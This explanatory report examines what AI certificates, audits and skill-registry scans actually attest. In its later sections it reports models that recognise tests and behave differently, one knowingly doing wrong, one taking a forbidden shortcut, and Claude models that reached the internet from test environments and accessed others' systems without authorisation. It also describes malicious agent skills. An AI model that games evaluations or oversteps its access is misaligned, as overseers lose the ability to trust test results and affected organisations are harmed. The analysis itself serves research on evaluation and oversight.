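| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. This is plausible, but the 6.8% in the bottom row is weak support for it. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, which the table counts as not flagged, and it flagged the other 14.

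The verdicts also cannot show which scanner is right, because the AI reviewer saw the scanners' findings before deciding. To calculate a likelihood ratio for "Clean", someone would have to check independently whether the skills were harmful. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of several skill marketplaces, treats scan results as alerts rather than proof because no reliable set of known malicious skills exists.

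Scan verdicts are easy to misread. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a clean skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, because of the access the skill needs. A controller for Roku televisions was marked suspicious because it did not properly disclose some ways to control it, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. A publisher mark would have been accurate in that case, but it would not have shown whether the skill was safe. Even "Malicious" can refer to a breach of the registry's policy that need not harm the person who installs the software, as with a browser tool designed to get around websites' restrictions on bots.

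### Harmful skills after scanning began

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026. ClawHub had by then introduced VirusTotal and ClawScan but had not yet added SkillSpector. The team found five harmful skills that users could still download. Three delivered malware, one steered financial advice towards products that earned its publisher a commission, and one used agents in a cryptocurrency scheme that benefited its operator. ClawHub's automated review had passed at least one of the malware skills and had given no verdict on another. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

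Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined, so its five cases do not give an error rate. A larger search suggests that the problem was not confined to a few skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detection tool that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Two of the researchers checked them by hand and judged 400 to be malicious and the other 220 to be false alarms. Of the 400, 262 were previously unreported skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already advertised security checks. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings.

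The financial skills show why better malware detection would not be enough. A skill can contain no conventional malware and still direct an agent to serve its publisher at the user's expense. A clean antivirus scan, even an accurate one, does not rule this out.

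## What certificates for AI systems attest

ClawHub's marks apply to single add-ons. Companies can also get certificates for a whole AI system or for how they manage AI, and some laws require such checks. The table compares five schemes, and in all of them the company being assessed either pays the assessor or assesses itself.

| Scheme | What the assessor checks | Who assesses | How often | What the public sees | What failure leads to |
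|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Yearly, in a three-year cycle | A certificate | Corrections, or no certificate |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent | An outside auditor | Technical tests every quarter | A certificate | Corrections, or no certificate |
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | The provider itself | Before sale and after major changes | A CE mark and usually a database entry | Fines or removal from the market |
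| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a developer follows the Act and its own safety framework | A third party the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| New York City Local Law 144 | How a hiring tool treats groups of applicants | An independent auditor | Yearly | A summary of the results | Nothing for a bad result; fines for a missing audit |

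### Certified management

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation has to set goals, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certification body reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them.

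The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so it sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of harmful answers. Suppose two firms sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One tolerates a dangerous mistake in every 1,000 answers and the other in every 100,000. Both could be certified if they assessed the risk, put someone in charge of it and kept to their own limits. A buyer who compared only the certificates would miss the hundredfold difference in the rate of dangerous mistakes each firm tolerates. A certificate also covers only the parts of the organisation that it names.

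Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had by September 2026 reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases are consistent with the certificate, because a company can record incidents, investigate them and assign responsibility, as the standard expects, and still have them. The certificate is therefore better evidence of how a company will handle incidents than of whether its models will cause them.

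### Tests of agents, and a new seal

AIUC-1 comes closer to assessing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, created it. Assessors review a particular agent's safeguards and run technical tests, for example to see whether the agent leaks customers' data.

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced that companies could combine a SOC 2 assessment, which covers the company's controls, with an AIUC-1 assessment, which covers the agent. They call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The SOC 2 part is only as good as the accountant's work, which was the subject of the allegations against Delve's auditors.

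Assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). If an update introduces a fault at a random moment, the next quarterly test comes about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with six months for a yearly test. More frequent testing helps only if the test can detect the fault, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

AIUC's insurance business could give it a reason to be strict. If insuring a careless agent cost AIUC $40,000 a year more in expected claims than insuring a careful one, it would lose money by accepting a $20,000 fee for an undeserved pass. The incentive is weaker if few certified companies buy the insurance or if the policy excludes the most likely harms. The incentive is also weaker for the outside auditor, who does not pay the claims.

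On 5 November 2026 AIQA Global, which describes itself as the first independent AI governance ratings firm, launched the AIQA Certified Product Seal. Its press release, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), says in its headline that buyers "can check for the AIQA seal". How a company runs its AI is a matter of governance, as with ISO/IEC 42001, but because this seal is attached to a product, shoppers could easily take it as a verdict on the product's answers. The seal is also too new to have a track record, so nobody can yet know whether its holders cause fewer problems than other companies.

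### The CE mark on AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the CE mark to "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers areas including risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most providers may carry out the assessment without any outside check.

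| Kind of system | Who may assess it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and migration | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider alone if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an authorised outside body | 2 December 2027 |
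| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever the existing law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the first two rows and 2 August 2027 for the third. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these to the dates in the table. A CE mark already on a product containing AI may therefore relate to another law, such as the rules on electrical safety. Most systems sold before the new dates will be exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, so a missing mark will not mean much at first either.

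In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. The provider usually also registers the system in an EU database. As on other CE-marked goods, an identification number appears with the mark only if an outside body took part in the assessment, so the mark on a hiring tool will normally have none.

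A provider can also conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations and do not get a CE mark. The mark on a hiring tool built on such a model would cover the tool for its intended use, but not the model's other uses.

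*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's obligations for high-risk systems as mainly self-regulatory. Self-assessment can still be informative if dishonest providers expect to be caught. Authorities can demand the documents, and a provider that breaks its obligations faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher). How informative the mark is will depend largely on how often authorities check.

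### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its law is the first in the United States to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

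Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes ordinary errors, bias and privacy violations.

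The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act, including by following its own framework. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore receive a favourable audit, just as a website could keep every promise in a permissive privacy policy. But the auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements, so the report should contain much more than a pass or fail.

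The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor that gives a harsh verdict can still lose next year's contract. Gujarat assigned auditors at random and had their work independently rechecked, but the Act requires neither. It requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, but does not require a licence or accreditation.

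Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make them work on its premises and limit what they copy or write down. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

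An unfavourable report does not automatically stop a developer from selling its model. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A published report of serious deviations could cost a developer far more in lost customers, if readers can still understand it after redactions.

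### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatories' names on it than rules. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
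3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms similarly. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under assessment will help decide what the assessments measure.

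Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover two different jobs. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while an auditor might check whether staff followed the company's procedures for such tests. Two companies could both honour the accord but learn quite different things about their models.

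In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders need evaluators who can see the unpublished information. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in a developer or depend on one financially or operationally.

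The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter conditions. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its methods, findings and access. Accenture, which Anthropic also lists as an evaluator, announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. That appears hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business, even if Accenture's evaluators are careful and honest. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

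### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

Several US states are working out who may verify AI systems. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body that certifies models against specific claims or requirements. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two complementary California measures enacted in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards for IVOs. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directed a state commission to study licences for IVOs and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

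A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Illinois has allowed for such a law by letting a developer follow the federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if Illinois judges the federal requirements, including those on audits, to be at least substantially equivalent.

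A buyer can learn from a register that an auditor is allowed to work, but not how closely the auditor examined a particular developer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to describe how thorough an audit is. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. Access and scrutiny increase with each level, up to Level 4, which is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

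The audit levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusions, whatever those conclusions are. A Level 2 audit might find that a model is dangerous, while a Level 1 audit might find no problems with a safer one. If a developer put only "Level 2 audited" on its website, readers could easily mistake the depth of the audit for a safety rating, so the label would have to include the result.

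### New York City's posted audits

New York City provides the best evidence so far on how companies behave when a law requires AI audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates in the city.

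The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it posts the figure. The label "audited under Local Law 144" therefore does not mean that a tool passed a test for bias.

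For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted report is ignoring the law or has decided that its tool is exempt, and some employers may have no such tool to audit.

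The results that employers did post look reassuring. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, according to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. But an employer usually learns its results before it has to post them. If they are bad, it can stop using the tool, reconsider whether the law applies or simply not publish. A hypothetical group of 1,000 audited employers shows how strongly this could affect the posted results:

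| Audit result | Employers | Share that post | Posted audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 700 | 6% | 42 |
| Unfavourable | 300 | 1% | 3 |

Only 4.5% of these employers post an audit, about the same share as in the real study. Of the posted audits, 93% are favourable, compared with 70% of all the audits. Nobody can see the missing audits in New York, so nobody knows whether employers there behave this way, and the posted audits can't be used to judge how fair the city's hiring tools are overall.

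Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no public collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier result was lost to anyone who had not saved it.

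The posted figures can also hide problems. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also advances 5 of 30 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 50 of 130, and the ratio would fall to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often conceal a violation of the four-fifths rule.

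The measure for tools that score applicants has a different weakness. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

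Enforcement has been weak. The State Comptroller's office examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations that the agency had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter few employers if the agency rarely finds a violation, and the duty to post has been close to voluntary in practice.

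Even a visible audit may not help the people it is meant to protect. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices, based on a study in which Consumer Reports partnered with Wright and colleagues.

### The dispute over standards

Audit firms want professional rules for AI audits. Desai, who runs Schellman, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosed methods and conflicts of interest, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors whom others would undercut.

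The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. If buyers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, the cheaper firm wins the work, which is the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. But accreditation shows mainly that a firm is competent and follows its procedures. A fully accredited firm could still be the evaluator in Schellman's example, who agrees to a narrow scope, tests properly and issues a favourable report.

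The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave lawmakers input on the Illinois and California measures, compares AI auditors with the large accounting firms. It argues that these firms stake their reputations on their work and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Andersen's collapse shows that a firm can suffer badly for a failed audit, but the risk of losing so much did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

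Developers and evaluators who support outside assessment may benefit from it themselves. Anthropic can use favourable findings to reassure customers and regulators without publishing sensitive information, and a company of its size can afford several evaluators. Many signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter work in evaluation and could gain work if every developer had to embed evaluators. But they also demand editorial control and limits on other business, which would restrict what evaluation organisations can earn from developers.

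Civil society groups worry more about what the audits will leave out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed audit system could overlook the most important risks and the harms that affect people most, and could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives New York City's law as an example, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center is a non-profit that does not sell audits, but its donors include technology companies.

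The Illinois Act addresses only catastrophic risks, so even an excellent audit under it might not check whether a model gives biased advice. That limit is reasonable for one law, but a developer could describe itself simply as "independently audited", and few customers would look up what the audit covered.

Better auditors would still face the technical problem of measuring AI systems reliably. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A strict accreditation scheme could therefore certify that auditors correctly follow methods that do not work well.

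Cost is another concern, even for Desai, who sells the service. If assurance is too expensive for small developers, part of the market will go without it. A $50,000 assessment would be 5% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. Buyers who insist on a certificate would then favor larger developers, and they couldn't tell a careful small developer from a careless one. Illinois avoids this by exempting smaller developers from its audit, but customers can still demand a commercial certificate from a supplier of any size.

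Governments may also have economic reasons to want the industry to grow. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, valued the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and suggested that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. These figures measure the industry's earnings, which could be just as high if its certificates were worthless.

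### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing certified and uncertified AI systems on outcomes such as security breaches, harmful answers or discrimination. Edelman made such a comparison for TRUSTe's seal. Without one for AI systems, the likelihood ratio of an AI certificate is unknown. Careful companies, or companies with worried customers, may be more likely to seek ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certification, and either tendency would affect the ratio before an assessor checked anything.

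Suppose 5% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and the rate for certified agents is half that. Researchers comparing the two groups would need about 900 agents in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to look for incidents in the same way in both groups, since certified companies may be better at noticing and reporting their own.

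This method will not work for frontier developers, because there are only a few large ones and Illinois will require all of them to be audited. Compulsory audits remove adverse selection but also leave no unaudited group for comparison. Researchers could instead check whether developers with better audit reports later have fewer incidents. Illinois will collect the necessary data, because developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the Act exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, and the state's annual summaries, due from January 2029, will contain only anonymous, aggregated information about them. The state could therefore test whether its audits predict incidents, but outside researchers would have to rely on incidents that become public in other ways.

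## Why a passed test may not describe the AI system in use

Even if an auditor tests an AI system carefully and reports the result honestly, the badge can still mislead customers. The system may have changed since the test, the developer may have published only the best of many results, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of testing.

### Changes after the test

An AI agent combines a model with instructions, tools, permissions, sources of information and safeguards, and a change to any of these can alter what the agent does. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating such systems, therefore treats evidence as valid only for the configuration, conditions and period of the test. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, so a change to one component does not invalidate all the evidence. The response to a change ranges from a note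 in the record to a new test.

Suppose an online shop's customer service agent has a certificate covering two claims. The first, that the agent does not reveal one customer's data to another, depends on how the model behaves. The second, that it cannot refund more than $100, holds because the payment software rejects larger amounts.

| Change | "Does not reveal other customers' data" | "Cannot refund more than $100" |
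|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Void until retested | Still valid |
| Access to another customer database | Void until retested | Still valid |
| A second way to issue refunds | Needs review | Void until retested |
| New colours in the chat window | Still valid | Still valid |

The refund limit still applies when the model is replaced because it never depended on the model's choices. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that analyse data. If software restricts the model to a set of approved analyses, and the validation accounted for any choice among them, the operator can replace the model or edit its prompt without validating the system again.

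Many updates are supposed to change behaviour, so limiting the total amount of change is of little use. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare in advance where an update should act and then measure how many decisions change elsewhere. Suppose the shop updates how its agent handles refund questions, which make up 10% of its traffic. If the update changes half of those decisions and 0.2% of the others, about 5% of all decisions change, but very few change outside the declared area. The measure also counts improvements outside that area, so it doesn't show whether an update helped.

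According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), European law requires a new CE certification when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that describes its future updates broadly may therefore be able to keep its mark through large changes. Aviation has a stricter default for the software tools used in certification. Under its DO-330 standard, a change invalidates the earlier evidence unless the applicant shows that the change doesn't matter, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains.

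A model's name may not identify what a customer gets. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable's safeguards pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the same problem forced outside testers of the earlier Fable 5 to choose between scoring the model alone and scoring the whole system, including refusals and substitutions.

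Retesting can be expensive. Anthropic's main behavioural audit took about 4,100 sessions per model, some containing dozens of conversations. Its check with the safeguards switched on took about 720 simpler sessions. If a test finds no failures in n independent sessions, the tester can rule out a failure rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is 0.07% for 4,100 sessions and 0.4% for 720. AIUC-1 requires technical tests every quarter. Repeating the larger audit that often would take 16,400 sessions a year, and repeating it after weekly updates would take more than 213,000.

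One remedy is a version-bound certificate, which identifies the tested configuration and lapses when a relevant part changes. It works best for software that customers download, because they can compare the file's hash with the one on the certificate. Customers of an online service usually see only a product name and have to trust the provider to report changes. The certificate also doesn't account for changes outside the system, such as new kinds of users or new tricks aimed at an agent on the websites it reads.

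### The best of many attempts

Developers can also make a fair test misleading by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and scores the models by which answers users vote for. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

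Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and they used its models to test the effect. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but noise is exactly what a developer exploits by picking the highest score. Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants, and each score equals the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score is:

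true quality + σ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The margins of error for the identical copies are about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11.

| Equally good variants tested | m(n) | Average excess of the best score over true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
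| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points |

The effect is larger on a pass/fail badge. If a system's true quality is 1,200 and the pass mark is 1,215, it has about a 9% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 59% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. As with shopping for ratings, this can happen even if no tester is lenient.

LMArena puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the same formula with a σ of about 5. It also objects, fairly, that the researchers themselves chose the spread of scores in a simulation that appeared to show gains of 100 points. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

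LMArena also says that the leaderboard helps developers find their best models, and that any substantial gain has to come from real improvement. Variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, the top-scoring variant of ten would be about 24 points above the average, half from quality and half from luck. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena had not addressed this selection issue in its first public reply.

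New votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck from a model's score. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the score combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about half of the boost from luck remains when the label comes off. New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard is not the one customers use. When Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. One possible reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, optimised for conversation.

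A certifier can prevent selective publication by requiring developers to register each test in advance. The developer names the version, the test and the number of attempts, and the certifier publishes every result. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on how many variants a developer can test privately, for example three at a time.

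Registration does not show what a developer did beforehand. A developer could privately run a similar test on 50 models and register only the winner. If the private test has its own random errors, the winner's luck will not carry over to the official test. But a developer can also train a model specifically for the official test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of data from LMArena's leaderboard in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

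### Recognising the test

Every car sold in the United States must have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned on the full emissions controls only during it. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they were a poor guide to normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

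AI models can often recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agents' work came from a test or from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer commercial models did better than older ones from the same developer. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results do not show how often models think about tests unprompted.

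System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, provide some evidence on whether models notice when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently treated a situation as a test without saying so. It behaved well in some of these cases and knowingly did the wrong thing in others. Most of the cases came from an early version of the model and from records that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens.

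According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported internal evidence linking recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices were than the ones the model would otherwise have made. A customer needs that estimate to know how far to adjust the test result.

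### Whether behaviour differs

The evidence conflicts. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly describing what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and a wrong description lowered it substantially. The models may therefore have failed some tests because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

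Other results look more like Volkswagen's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls tentative, on a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested only one sentence in one task, and peralice chose that sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, so the average effect could be much smaller.

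In a 2025 experiment, researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.

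The effect of recognising a test probably varies with the model and the test, so a certifier has to measure it each time. Suppose 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a test, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If 40% of the unsafe models recognise the test and then pass as often as safe ones, half of all unsafe models pass, and the ratio falls to 1.9. A certifier that can't measure the effect can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that did so because the model seemed to recognise its test.

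The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because the company deliberately installed software to detect the test. Investigators could look for that software, and the company could be held responsible for it. A model can develop a tendency to think about tests without anyone designing it. Li and colleagues cite research in which this kind of reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 model purely from training to improve its abilities. The tendency is spread across the model's learned parameters, its developer may not know about it, and it can make test results worse as well as better. Even without deliberate deception, a badge can mislead customers just as badly.

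### Unannounced checks and monitoring

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it would add checks for software that detects emissions tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An unannounced check of an AI system likewise has to resemble ordinary use. This is hard, and Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal a test. When the UK AI Security Institute built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models much less often considered that they might be in a test. The institute still lists models' growing recognition of tests as a limit on its results.

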